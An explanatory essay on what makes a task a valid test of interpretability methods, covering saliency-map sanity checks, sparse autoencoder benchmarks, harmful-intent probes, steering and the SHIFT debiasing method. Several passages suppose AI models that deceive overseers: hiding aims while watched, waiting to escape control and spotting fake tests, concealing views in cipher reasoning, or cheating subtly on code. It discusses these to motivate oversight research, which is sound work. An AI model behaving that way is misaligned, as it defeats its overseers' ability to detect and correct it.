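# What Makes a Task a Valid Test of Interpretability Methods

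## Why interpretability needs test tasks, and five criteria for choosing them

Interpretability is the study of how an AI model turns its input into its output. Engineers choose a neural network's architecture, its training data and the rule that adjusts its weights, but training determines the procedure the network follows. They cannot simply read that procedure off the network's billions of weights. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of the field that tries to reconstruct it by examining the weights and the signals passing through them.

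Much of the interest in interpretability comes from AI safety. A model that behaves well under test might have the aims its developers wanted, or it might have other aims and behave well only because this serves them while someone is watching. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, points out that ordinary behavioural safeguards hold up poorly against such deception. Researchers hope that looking inside the model would tell the two cases apart. It is hard to find out whether any present method could do so, because most of the models in question do not exist yet, and nobody has a correct description of existing models to check an answer against. So researchers try their methods on stand-in tasks, and what they learn depends heavily on which tasks they pick.

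### The basic tools

A language model turns each word or word fragment of its input into a list of numbers, then rewrites that list layer by layer until it can predict the next word. These intermediate lists are the model's activations. Most interpretability tools are white-box methods because they read or change activations. Black-box methods use only the model's input and output, including any reasoning it writes down.

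A probe is a small classifier, often just a weighted sum, that takes a model's activations as input. For example, a researcher might record the activations for statements labelled true or false, then fit the weights so that the sum is high for one label and low for the other. High accuracy on new statements shows that the activations carry information about the label, but not that the model uses it.

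Researchers usually build a steering vector by running a model on two contrasting prompts and subtracting one set of activations from the other. They then add the vector to the model's activations while it answers a different prompt. If the vector captures flattery, adding it should make the answers more flattering, and subtracting it should make them less so.

Probes and steering vectors both need a researcher who already knows which concept to look for. The sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to do without that. Its starting point is the observation that a single artificial neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts, and the guess that a network stores many more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction among the activations. An SAE is a second, smaller network that rewrites an activation x as a combination of entries from a large dictionary:

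x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

Each d is a direction in the dictionary, and each z is how strongly that direction is active. For any given input, nearly all the z's are zero. Training minimises ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁, where x̂ is the reconstructed activation. The first term penalises poor reconstruction, the second penalises using many directions at once, and λ sets the weight of the second relative to the first. Researchers hope that a person can name a direction by looking at the inputs that activate it. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, with dictionaries of 73,728 directions, 32 for each of the 2,304 numbers in an activation.

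Model organisms are test subjects that a researcher makes by fine-tuning a model (training it further on chosen data) until it has a known property, such as a hidden goal. The researcher then studies the model or gives it to colleagues who do not know what the property is.

Researchers disagree about which techniques count as interpretability. Sam Marks, in *Principles for Picking Practical Interpretability Projects*, reserves the word for techniques that rely on human understanding of a model's internal computation. By that definition, a probe used purely as a classifier does not count, because it works without anyone understanding that computation. The distinction matters for choosing test tasks because a probe can get the best score on a task without helping anyone understand the model.

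### Illusory and unimportant insights

Marks, who leads a safety research team at Anthropic, has described two worries he has when reading interpretability research. An insight may be illusory, looking compelling when it is an artefact of the method, or it may be true but unimportant because nothing follows from it.

His favourite example of an illusory insight is the saliency map, which marks the parts of a picture that an image classifier's answer supposedly depended on. The simplest version computes how much the score for the chosen class would change if each pixel changed slightly, and shows larger values as brighter. In a photograph of a bird, the bright region tends to trace the bird, so it is natural to conclude that the classifier relied on the bird.

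Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested that conclusion by replacing the network's trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the top, until all the weights were random. They redrew the maps at each stage. In a separate experiment, they trained a network on data with shuffled labels. Such a network can memorise its training images (theirs got more than 95 per cent of them right) but can only guess on new ones. A map that explains what a network has learned should look very different after either change.

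For two popular methods, Guided Backprop and Guided GradCAM, the maps from randomised networks hardly differed from the originals. The maps from plain gradients and GradCAM did change, so those methods passed. Integrated gradients was one of a few methods that fell in between. The bird was still visible in its maps after random weights had replaced several blocks of the network, but the signs of the values had lost all correlation with the original almost at once, which a person glancing at the picture would miss. Adebayo and colleagues also ran an edge detector, which uses no trained model, over the same photographs. Its output looked very similar to that of the methods that failed.

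Some saliency methods failed the randomisation test and others passed, but *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) got a different result when it repeated the test on specially built images. Each image contained several objects, only one of which determined the label. On these images, both plain and guided backpropagation passed, so the test no longer gave any reason to prefer one to the other. The randomisation test is itself a task, and its result depends on the data.

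Researchers now know to compare against a random network. Marks worries that they tend to devise such control experiments too late, after a new kind of claim has already convinced people, when the experiment would have exposed it.

Unimportant insights are harder to illustrate, because control experiments don't reveal them. Marks imagines a researcher who discovers that a numerical quirk makes GPT-2's internal vector for the phrase "tough luck" 1.00001 times too long. The finding would be correct but useless. A more realistic example is research that makes real progress towards a goal so distant that the progress is barely noticeable. Some neuroscientists have hoped that their field would produce a strong truth serum. As far as Marks knows, it has produced none that works better than alcohol. He admits to knowing little neuroscience, but the comparison is fair, because in interpretability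 it is equally hard to tell whether a useful tool is two discoveries away or two hundred.

### Why reconstruction error did not settle the matter

Interpretability researchers have had plenty of metrics to improve. The standard one for SAEs is reconstruction quality at a given sparsity, where sparsity is the number of dictionary directions active on a typical input. Researchers can measure quality by the squared error, or they can replace the activation x with its reconstruction x̂ and measure how much worse the model's next-word predictions become. The second measure runs from 0, as bad as deleting the activation, to 1, as good as the original. A new SAE design counts as an advance if it reconstructs better with the same number of active directions.

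In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team expresses some regret about a period of work of this kind. The team spent much of 2024 on SAEs and found designs that improved the score. A perfect score would have been wonderful but was never realistic, and nobody could say how useful a smaller but still substantial error was, or what level of error would be good enough for any particular purpose. Neel Nanda, who leads the team, said more bluntly in a talk that month, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, that he had not learned much in the first half of 2024 (Nanda, 2025). The team learned more once it tried SAEs on concrete tasks, where the results were often disappointing.

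The measure also has problems of its own. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) note in *SAEBench*, a suite of tests for SAEs, that an infinitely large dictionary could reconstruct every activation perfectly with a single active direction, by having an entry for each activation, and would explain nothing. Rewarding sparsity can also distort what an SAE learns. Since every pig is a mammal, an SAE can use fewer active directions by learning one for "pig" and another for "mammal, except pigs". The second looks like a mammal detector but misses pigs. Karvonen and colleagues conclude that a good reconstruction curve is "necessary but not sufficient". Barez and colleagues add that even an accurate reconstruction of an activation reveals little about how the model computes it, since the SAE may compute it differently.

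A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can reconstruct activations well while missing most of the true features. Korznikov and colleagues measured this gap on artificial data, using 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space as the features. They generated activations with about 20 features active at a time and trained four SAE designs of exactly the right size. When some features were much more common than others, as happens in real models, all four designs accounted for about 71 per cent of the variance in the data. Three of them recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the true features, nearly all of them the most common ones, while the fourth recovered 43 per cent.

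Nobody has a list of the true features of a real language model, so Korznikov and colleagues used a control much like the one for saliency maps. They trained SAEs with some of their parameters frozen at random values or kept close to them. These restricted SAEs scored 0.87 against 0.90 for normal ones on how well a language model can describe their features, 0.69 against 0.72 on detecting labelled concepts, and 0.73 against 0.72 on making targeted edits to the model's knowledge. The version kept near its random start is a less severe control than it sounds, because it must keep a cosine similarity of only 0.8 with that start. Each direction can therefore turn by about 37 degrees, which may allow a good deal of learning. Even so, good scores on these tests cannot establish that an SAE has found the features a model uses.

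Replacing one internal score with several has helped only somewhat. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited six SAEBench measures. Two of them, both meant to show how cleanly an SAE separates concepts, fell during training at some settings, so an untrained SAE would have scored better than a trained one. On several others, the top scorer among similar SAEs changed each time Chanin retrained them from a new random start. The most reliable measure was how well a few SAE features can classify text, averaged over 113 labelled datasets.

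### From downstream applications to proxy tasks

Marks's remedy is to test interpretability research on goals that do not mention interpretability, which he calls downstream applications. "Make this model more honest" is one such goal. "Find the circuit that implements this behaviour" is not, because only an interpretability method could achieve it, so the method would be judged by its own standards. On the honesty goal, we can compare a white-box method with instructing the model to be honest, showing it some examples, or fine-tuning it on the same data. If the white-box method does better than these baselines, the insight behind it is less likely to be trivial. It is also less likely to be an illusion, since an illusion should not help with a practical task.

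This rests on a view that not everyone in the field shares, that how a network produces its behaviour matters only because of the behaviour. Marks asks whether one would rather have an AI doctor that is right 99 per cent of the time or one that is right 95 per cent of the time and fully interpretable. He expects most people would choose the more accurate one.

Google DeepMind's team took up the idea and tied it to safety. It defines a proxy task as an objective task that gives empirical feedback and tracks progress towards a "North Star", the real problem the work is meant to solve, which can also be called the task's safety use. For example, the safety use might be to identify hidden goals in powerful future systems. Researchers cannot practise on those systems, so a proxy task could be to train a hidden goal into a present-day model and ask researchers who do not know the goal to find it.

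Google DeepMind gives two reasons for replacing the older term. First, success on a downstream application is evidence that an insight is true, but the application may still be irrelevant to anything that matters. Naming the safety use forces the researcher to explain the relevance. Second, the word "proxy" reminds researchers that the task is not the goal. People who optimise hard for a measure tend to get results that fit its quirks. The team's example is a lie detector that reacts only when a model writes something like "I should lie now". It could score perfectly on a collection of such cases and be useless against a model that deceives strategically without announcing it.

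The team recommends judging a proxy task by asking whether success on it would make you believe you had made progress on the real problem. Reconstruction error fails this test. A researcher who halved it would have a better SAE by the field's own measure, but no particular reason to think that detecting deception, for example, had become easier.

The question allows tasks about understanding. A researcher who thinks she knows why a model deceives in some situation can predict which small change to the prompt will stop it, and then try the change. The result is visible in the model's behaviour, so a sceptic who has never heard of SAEs can check it. The team regards this as better evidence than a statement such as "this SAE feature is causally important and seems to represent deception", which relies on the concepts in doubt. Barez and colleagues treat research driven by proxy tasks as one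 of six orientations in the field. Others aim at a complete account of a model's mechanisms, and some of their proponents doubt that tasks should steer research at all.

### Five criteria

Deciding whether a task is a valid test of interpretability methods takes judgement, and two researchers can disagree about the same task. Five more specific criteria help show where they disagree.

| Criterion | Question to put to the task | A task that fails |
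|---|---|---|
| Known ground truth | Does someone know the right answer independently of the method under test? | Listing the "true features" of a real language model, for which no answer key exists |
| Resistance to supervised learning | Would labelling examples and training on them fail to solve it? | Detecting flattery in chatbot replies, when labelled replies are cheap |
| Safety relevance | Which safety use does it stand in for, and would success change anyone's view of that problem? | Lowering an SAE's reconstruction error by a few per cent |
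| Realism | Do the model, the behaviour and the investigator's access resemble the eventual case? | Catching lies that the model announces in writing |
| Sensitivity to understanding | Would someone with a wrong account of the model's computation score worse? | Extracting a secret that the model gives up when asked |

Ground truth comes first because without it a convincing wrong answer gets the same mark as a right one. This risk is greatest when the answer is a model's confession. Marks notes that someone who extracts bomb-making instructions from a model can check them. But a model pressed for its secrets may produce a false one, and an investigator with no independent knowledge can't tell. Researchers deal with this by building model organisms, in which they plant the answer in advance.

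The second criterion is resistance to supervised learning (training on examples labelled with the right answer). According to Marks, standard machine learning can train a model to produce good outputs if there is a supply of inputs and a way to tell good outputs from bad. As he puts it, "If you can behaviorally observe the problem, you can fix the problem." An interpretability method will probably lose on such tasks, and the result will reveal little about how useful it is on others. The interesting tasks are those where supervised learning is hard to apply, either because the people overseeing the model don't know enough to judge its outputs or because they can't get the data they need. Suppose that every X-ray with pneumonia in a training set comes from hospital A and every healthy one from hospital B. A classifier can then score perfectly by recognising the hospital, and collecting pneumonia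 X-rays from hospital B might require moving sick patients there. Someone who could see that the classifier relies on the hospital, and remove that reliance, would fix a problem that more training on the same images could not.

Marks acknowledges that the claim that supervised learning "could not" solve a task needs qualification. Outside research, the sensible response to bad data is usually to try harder to get better data, so the claim holds only relative to the data that the rules let a competitor collect.

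To be relevant to safety, a proxy task must correspond to a specific safety problem. Nanda's example is a model that has put a serious security hole into important monitoring code. Its developers would need to establish whether the model was confused or meant harm, because the right response depends on the answer. A task in which investigators explain a puzzling but harmless action by a current model could stand in for this problem. Explaining how a toy network adds numbers may be excellent science, but anyone proposing it as a proxy task needs to explain how it would be useful for safety.

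Realism is how closely the stand-in resembles what it stands for. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (2026), a proposal for a competition on mathematical reasoning, objects that existing benchmarks contribute little to understanding frontier models because they use rudimentary or synthetic settings, such as small transformers with planted algorithms. Google DeepMind's team wants a more convincing argument from projects on toy models, tiny language models and constructed model organisms than from projects on behaviour found in deployed systems. Realism also depends on what investigators can access. To imitate overseeing an AI whose outputs are beyond human judgement, the team suggests forbidding investigators to read the model's outputs and letting them show the outputs only to a weaker model. Some problems have no decent stand-in yet. The team thinks that detecting deception in models that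 reason in vectors instead of words is extremely important, but that most people should wait to study it until it is clearer what those models will look like.

The last criterion applies the lesson of the saliency maps to choosing tasks. A score is sensitive to understanding if it falls when the understanding is wrong. Researchers can test this by substituting something worthless, such as a randomised network or a scrambled explanation, and checking whether the results reveal the change. A task can also reward a shortcut that works. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) point out in *Pando* that the most common shortcut with language models is to ask the model. If a model will describe its own behaviour accurately when prompted, an investigator with white-box tools may succeed because of the prompting but credit the tools. They call this the elicitation confounder, where elicitation means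 getting a model to reveal what it knows. Researchers can control for this by giving a second investigator the same conversation with the model but no tools.

Few tasks meet all five criteria, partly because the criteria conflict. For *Pando*, Zhong and colleagues fine-tuned 720 copies of Gemma-2-2B to answer yes or no according to small decision trees, with questions such as whether logging is off and whether the risk score exceeds 70. They know exactly which facts decide each answer, so they can check every detail of an investigator's explanation. But no developer will ever need to find a three-question decision tree in a model, and Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that they gave up some realism for control. They argue that failures still count because a method that struggles in so simple a setting is unlikely to cope with a real audit. That is reasonable if the planted rule is easier to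 find, but it may not be easier in every respect, since a rule added by brief fine-tuning could leave different traces in a model from a habit formed over the whole of its training. The *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* instead gives up some control for realism. It uses strong models working on hard problems, without ground truth about their internals, and tests whether interpretability can distinguish stable reasoning from brittle strategies that fail when the problems change.

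## Detecting labelled concepts: a task that supervised learning already solves

Concept classification is one of the simplest proxy tasks tried on SAEs. A researcher trains a classifier on a model's activations to distinguish texts labelled as having some property from texts labelled as lacking it. If the property is that the user wants help with something harmful, a company could run the classifier on every conversation to catch misuse. To test the SAE, the researcher checks whether the classifier does better when its input is a list of SAE features instead of the raw activations.

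One reason to doubt this is that an SAE computes its features from the activations, so the features cannot contain information that the activations lack, and may well contain less. A probe trained directly on activations can also use any direction, while an SAE probe can only combine directions in the SAE's dictionary. Some researchers hoped this restriction would help. A probe with thousands of inputs can overfit to chance patterns in its training data. If the SAE's directions match the concepts the model uses, a probe limited to a few of them should overfit less.

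### Sparse probing on 113 datasets

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested this hope on 113 yes-or-no classification datasets, mainly with the model Gemma-2-9B. The questions ranged from whether a headline made the front page to whether a sentence contains the phrase "living room". For each text, they took the activations at the last token (a word or word fragment) and passed them through an SAE. They ranked the SAE's features by how much each one's average value differed between positive and negative examples, kept the top 16 or 128, and fitted a logistic regression (a weighted sum converted into a probability) to those alone.

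The baselines were five standard methods that used the raw activations, including logistic regression, boosted decision trees and a small neural network. The measure was AUC, the probability that a classifier gives a random positive example a higher score than a random negative one. Guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect classifier gets 1.

Kantamneni and colleagues imitated a practitioner choosing a tool. For each dataset, they picked the method with the best score on validation data, then recorded its score on separate test data. This avoids the inflated result a researcher could easily get by training probes on many SAEs and reporting whichever did best on the test data. They ran the procedure once with SAE probes among the candidates and once without, and the difference in test scores measures what SAEs add.

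With plenty of balanced data, this procedure picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average test score went down slightly. That was not very surprising, because an ordinary probe already works well with enough good data. The researchers then made the data worse by cutting the number of training examples to as few as two, varying the share of positive examples from 5 to 95 per cent, and flipping up to half of the labels. SAE probes did not meaningfully improve the average score in any of these settings.

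They also tried eight tasks in which the test texts differed in kind from the training texts, for example by being in another language. Plain logistic regression often did better than the SAE probe. One feature, which an automatic labelling method had described as responding to mentions of living rooms, picked out the right English sentences with an AUC of 0.99. After translation into French, its AUC was 0.64, and it did not respond to the French phrase at all, although anyone relying on the description would have expected it to.

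In 2024 Bricken and colleagues had reported in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread that SAE features were better than raw activations for bioweapons classifiers in a few situations, though they also called raw activations a strong baseline. Their classifier used each feature's highest value anywhere in the text, not just at the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues copied this, the share of datasets on which SAE probes won rose from 2.2 to 19.6 per cent, but the ordinary probes still used only the last token. Once those probes also had a good way of combining tokens, the SAEs' share fell to 8.7 per cent. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the team says that it had wanted SAEs to win, but that they repeatedly looked promising until a serious search turned up a stronger baseline.

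Individual successes are compatible with these results. Gallifant and colleagues beat single-token probes on safety-related datasets with a modified SAE method, and the classifier that Nguyen and colleagues built for personal information is another case in favour of SAEs. A few wins are to be expected across 113 datasets, but practitioners need a way to know in advance which datasets those will be, and choosing by validation score did not provide one.

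The most interesting result for SAEs came from label errors that were already in a dataset rather than added by researchers. In CoLA, a well-known dataset of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical, one SAE feature seemed to respond to ungrammatical text but often disagreed with the labels. Kantamneni and colleagues used three language models to judge 1,000 of the sentences, and the majority verdict contradicted the label in 25 per cent of cases. On those sentences the single feature did considerably better than logistic regression, though the two were about equally accurate over all the sentences. A probe trained on wrong labels can learn their mistakes, which an SAE avoids because it is trained without labels. Even so, logistic regression had also flagged many of the mislabelled sentences. The result is also a reason to check a dataset's labels before treating them as ground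 truth, since a quarter of them can be wrong.

### Harmful intent and a failed prediction

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, published a closer study of one concept, harmful intent in a user's prompt. The label depended on what the user wanted, regardless of how the model responded. A request for help with a crime was still labelled harmful even if a jailbreak (wording designed to get round a model's refusals) succeeded.

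Smith and colleagues trained the probes on 4,046 prompts. Some harmful prompts included jailbreaks, and some harmless ones contained alarming text inside an innocent request, such as counting the text's words. The main test used another 3,850 prompts from other datasets, with kinds of jailbreaks and innocent requests that were missing from the training data. The researchers expected SAE probes to beat an ordinary linear probe only on these unfamiliar prompts, because a probe limited to a few concepts should be less likely to pick up superficial patterns.

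The ordinary probe scored 1.0 on familiar prompts and 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. A probe using a single SAE feature could not fit the training data. With about 20 features, the SAE probe did almost perfectly on familiar prompts but clearly worse on unfamiliar ones, the opposite of the prediction. Training the SAEs further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap.

Smith and colleagues considered several explanations and guessed that a mixture of them was responsible. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few of the model's concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE would struggle. Or it may be such a combination, but the SAE may have learned some of those concepts badly or missed them. Missing concepts are plausible because most SAE designs found under a tenth of the true features in Korznikov and colleagues' artificial data, though SAEs may do better on real activations.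 An SAE may also represent superficial patterns just as neatly as meaningful ones, so using few features would not prevent reliance on superficial patterns.

One of their side experiments distinguishes between these explanations better than the main one. They trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations, so the probe was not restricted to a few features. It scored 0.0018 lower than a probe on the original activations on familiar prompts and 0.048 lower on unfamiliar ones. The reconstruction had evidently lost information that mattered more for recognising new kinds of prompt than for recognising the kinds in the training data.

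The task was a less than ideal way to compare SAEs with the baseline, because the baseline scored 0.999 and even the best possible SAE could only have matched it. But Smith and colleagues had said they would settle for an SAE that came close while doing something different, so the result was still disappointing by their own standard.

They also point out that they had already used an SAE to clean their data. In an early version, one of the features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts seemed to be a question-mark detector. All the questions were in the harmless set, and the harmful prompts were all instructions. They removed this and similar differences, which helped the ordinary probe as much as the SAE probe. They doubted that they would have noticed the problem using linear probes alone, although Kantamneni and colleagues found comparable flaws by looking at which ordinary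 text activates a probe most strongly. After these and similar results, the team cut back its work on improving SAEs, but it kept them as a tool for exploration and still thought they were promising for auditing models.

### Steering towards a concept

*AxBench* (Wu et al., 2025) compared SAEs with simple baselines on detecting concepts and on steering a model towards them. To get labelled text, Wu and colleagues had a language model answer instructions either normally or while including a given concept. Subtracting the average activations on text without the concept from the average on text with it gave a direction that detected the concept better than SAE features did.

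The steering test asks a model to write, say, a poem, while some intervention pushes it to bring in baseball. A second model, GPT-4o, marks the result from 0 to 2 for fluency (f), for following the instruction (i) and for including the concept (c). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

score = 3 / (1/f + 1/i + 1/c)

A poem with marks of 2, 2 and 1 gets 1.5, and a zero on any mark makes the whole score zero. This scoring matters because it is easy to force baseball into a text by steering so hard that the text stops making sense. Telling the model to mention baseball worked best, fine-tuning came next, and SAEs were well behind.

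Jørgensen and Hansen (*Steering LLMs?*, 2026) think AxBench underestimated SAEs because it relied on existing feature descriptions, which may be wrong, and applied the same steering strength to every feature. They instead matched features to the tags that users give their posts on Stack Exchange, a family of question-and-answer sites. They discarded rare tags and features with little influence on the model's output, kept the 50 best matches, and tuned the strength separately for each. With these changes, SAEs came close to the fine-tuning baseline but still did worse than prompting.

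That correction shows that bad labelling accounted for much of the SAEs' poor score, but it is weaker evidence that SAEs are a good way to steer. Keeping the best 50 matches restricts the test to concepts that the SAE represents well, and finding them took a lot of labelled text, which someone could also have used for training. Jørgensen and Hansen also suggest that prompting may be an unfair comparison because developers train these models to follow instructions. That seems right if the aim is to judge how much SAEs have learned, but a developer who wants a poem about baseball already has a model that follows instructions and has no reason not to prompt it.

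### Detection without labels

The comparison changes when no labels are available. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used a model's individual neurons, instead of an SAE, to detect harmful text. They chose neurons based on what activates them and what they contribute to the output, without labelled examples or further training. The chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than searching for keywords or similar passages, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labels. The neurons also steered models about as well as trained methods did.

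This slightly weakens the case for SAEs, which were meant to replace neurons that respond to several unrelated things. The companion post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, argues that earlier researchers paid too much attention to what makes a neuron fire. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B responds both to a question about password-cracking software (John the Ripper) and to one about the author of the fourth Gospel, but in both cases it contributes the name John to the output. In the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) reached a similarly favourable view of neurons the same month in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*.

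The neurons contained useful information, and selecting them took some understanding of what they do. But classifiers trained on labels were usually better at detection. Training on labels is therefore probably the better choice when they are available, though looking for a neuron may be a reasonable option when they aren't.

### A failure of the method or of the task?

Google DeepMind's results started a public argument about what they were evidence against. Nanda wrote that the team had been testing ambitious hopes that SAEs would represent concepts crisply and break activations down completely. He thought that if SAEs did this, they should have done better at detecting harmful intent.

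Marks disagreed. He thought that even an SAE that broke activations down perfectly into features people can understand might not yield sparse probes that generalise much better than ordinary ones. In his view, the experiment tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few sensible concepts, which is not specifically a claim about SAEs or even about neural networks. He was glad the team had run the experiment, but thought it exposed a limit of interpretability in general, in a setting where there had never been a strong reason to expect interpretability to help.

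Nanda answered that the probing study was only one of his reasons for changing his mind. Attempts at other practical tasks had failed too, SAEs had many known defects, and the few successes seemed niche or contrived. But he still defended the test, because people want to detect harmful intent and linear probes can do it. He would have been happy with SAEs that did almost as well as the probes. A large gap suggested to him that the SAEs had not found the right concepts, either because the model has no concept of harmful intent or because the SAEs were bad.

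Another commenter developed the first of these possibilities. Suppose the model has a concept, which the commenter called "schmarmful" intent, that agrees with the benchmark's definition of harmful intent 98 per cent of the time. An SAE that captured this concept exactly would score lower on the benchmark than a probe trained on the benchmark's labels, but the schmarmful feature would be the better one for predicting the model's behaviour. The commenter suggested testing SAEs on such a prediction instead, for instance predicting, when the model has read only part of a request, whether it will refuse.

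I think Marks is right that the failure of sparse probes cannot show that an SAE's features are wrong. But his objection doesn't apply to the experiment on reconstructed activations. That probe could use everything the SAE had kept, and it still did worse on unfamiliar prompts, so the SAE is at least partly at fault. Nanda's practical point also holds, because even a perfectly faithful SAE is the wrong tool for this job if a probe that takes little compute does better.

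Marks said he would consider the experiment fair if a person read the descriptions of the features and decided which ones the classifier could use. Kantamneni and colleagues had tried something similar on a small scale, with a language model in place of the person. The model ranked eight features by relevance to the task, and they dropped the lowest-ranked ones. On two of three tasks, this raised the AUC on altered texts by 0.024 and 0.052, far less than the alterations had lowered it.

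### When behaviour is not enough

In the same exchange, Marks complained that interpretability researchers had shown bad judgement in choosing practical tasks, and added that he should write more about what good ones would look like. He did so in his later essay on picking projects, where he argued that ordinary training can usually fix a problem if you have a supply of inputs and a way to judge the outputs. Classifying concepts with labelled examples and steering a model away from flattery using good and bad replies both meet these conditions by definition. In the studies above, interpretability methods mostly did worse than ordinary training on such tasks, as he would have expected.

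Marks sees more room for it where one of the two ingredients is missing. Sometimes people do not know enough to judge the behaviour. He gives the example of a chatbot that praises a user's pun after reasoning in what looks like gibberish. The reasoning is English in a simple letter-substitution cipher, and in it the chatbot calls the joke tired and overused. A grader who cannot decode it sees a friendly reply and nothing to correct. A more serious case is a coding model that cheats in ways too subtle for reviewers to catch. There are no reliable labels to train on, but the model's activations may still contain the information that it cheated.

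Marks says this kind of ignorance is not enough to make interpretability useful. The model must also have the missing information, and asking the model for it must fail. He thinks most work on classifying statements as true or false does not meet the second condition, because a well-written prompt asking the model to classify them would have been a very strong baseline. A better test would use statements that only the model can check, such as its claim that the code it wrote contains no cheating.

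In other cases, people could judge the behaviour but cannot get the inputs that would produce it. The hospital X-rays are one example. Another is a model that behaves well until it is certain it has a chance to escape human control. Testers can simulate such chances, but if the model detects that they are fake, it will act exactly as a trustworthy model would. Marks proposes overseeing the computation instead of the behaviour, by checking that a model gets the right answer for the right reasons. He attributes only about 35 per cent of interpretability's expected value to discovering problems that nobody anticipated, and most of the rest to this kind of oversight.

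A commenter asked whether this situation would arise in practice, since anyone willing to spend heavily on interpretability could spend as much on creating the missing data. The objection is a good one in the X-ray case, where the obstacle is mostly expense. It is weaker in the case of the model waiting for its chance, because testers may not be able to fake that chance convincingly, however much they spend.

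## Removing a spurious correlation, and what counts as a fair baseline

The pneumonia classifier that recognises the hospital relies on a spurious cue, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but that the classifier should not use. To study such cues, researchers use datasets that include examples where the cue does not predict the label, and they hold those examples back until the final test.

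*Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) tests the removal of a spurious correlation using Bias in Bios, a public collection of biographies labelled with each person's profession and gender. In the training data, all the professors are men and all the nurses are women. The task is to use this data to train a classifier that can still tell professors from nurses when each profession is half men and half women.

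Suppose the training set contains biographies of 50 male professors and 50 female nurses, and the test set contains 25 biographies for each of the four combinations of gender and profession. A classifier that labels every man a professor and every woman a nurse gets 100 per cent on the training set. On the test set it gets only the male professors and female nurses right, so it scores 50 per cent, the same as chance. A perfect profession classifier scores 100 per cent on both sets. The two classifiers have the same training accuracy, and they still would if we added more biographies of male professors and female nurses.

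The classifier that Marks and colleagues trained was close to the first kind. It was a linear classifier on the activations of Pythia-70M, a very small language model. On the balanced test set, it got the profession right 61.9 per cent of the time, while its answers matched the person's gender 87.4 per cent of the time. These figures imply that it correctly classified roughly 99 per cent of the male professors and female nurses, but only 25 per cent of the female professors and male nurses.

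### How SHIFT works

Marks and colleagues proposed a method called SHIFT, short for sparse human-interpretable feature trimming. It starts with SAEs trained at many points in the model. The next step is to find out which SAE features the classifier depends on. Switching off each feature in turn would be slow, so they estimated the effect from a gradient. If m measures the classifier's performance and a is a feature's activation, then

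m(feature off) − m(feature on) ≈ −a × ∂m/∂a

They made the estimate more accurate by taking the slope at ten points between a and zero. This left 67 features with a substantial effect.

Human reviewers then examined each of the 67 features, looking at the passages of ordinary text that activated it most and the words whose probability changed most when it was switched off. They judged 55 irrelevant to profession. Some of these promoted female-associated language in biographies of women. SHIFT sets the irrelevant features to zero whenever the classifier runs. As an optional last step, the researcher retrains the classifier on the same biased biographies with those features still off, which can restore accuracy lost by removing them.

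The table gives the results on the balanced set as percentages. A pure profession classifier would score 50 in the gender column. "Worst group" is the classifier's lowest accuracy among the four groups of people.

| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on biased data, unedited | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| Concept bottleneck probe | 83.3 | 60.1 | 67.7 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
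| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| 55 neurons removed, chosen using balanced data | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 |
| 55 features removed, chosen using balanced data | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

The concept bottleneck probe was the original baseline. It replaces the activations with scores for how closely the text's representation matches various named concepts, and trains a classifier on those scores alone. Marks has since said it was the only reasonable competing method the team could think of that could work without biographies of male nurses or female professors. The last three rows use the balanced data that the task withholds, so they show how well a method might do with that extra help and aren't competing methods. Choosing features by the SHIFT reviewers' judgements matched the overall accuracy of choosing them with the balanced data,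 so the judgements seem to have been good. The reviewers couldn't choose neurons this way because they could interpret essentially none of them.

### Deleting the gendered words

The post *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios probes* describes a much simpler method than SHIFT: removing pronouns, possessives and gendered honorifics from the biographies, then training an ordinary linear probe on the remaining text. At layer 1 of the model, the probe scored 93.7 per cent overall and 89.2 per cent on the worst group, slightly better than SHIFT with retraining.

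A second experiment in the post suggests why. A language model looks up each token in a table of vectors, called the embedding, before it takes any context into account. Features in the embedding can therefore represent little more than which words are present. Ten of the 55 features SHIFT deleted were in the embedding, and switching off only those ten gave 85.6 per cent accuracy overall and 72.3 per cent on the worst group. Switching off only the other 45 gave 84 and 58.5 per cent. This suggests that much of SHIFT's success came from features that do roughly what a word list does.

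The comparison is less one-sided than it looks from the headline figures. SHIFT's classifier used layer 4, and at that layer the word-deletion probe scored 86.5 per cent, well below SHIFT with retraining. Choosing layer 1 because it did best on the balanced set would use information that the task forbids. But the result still undermines the task as a test of interpretability, because someone who knows nothing about the model's computation can get a very good score with a list of pronouns.

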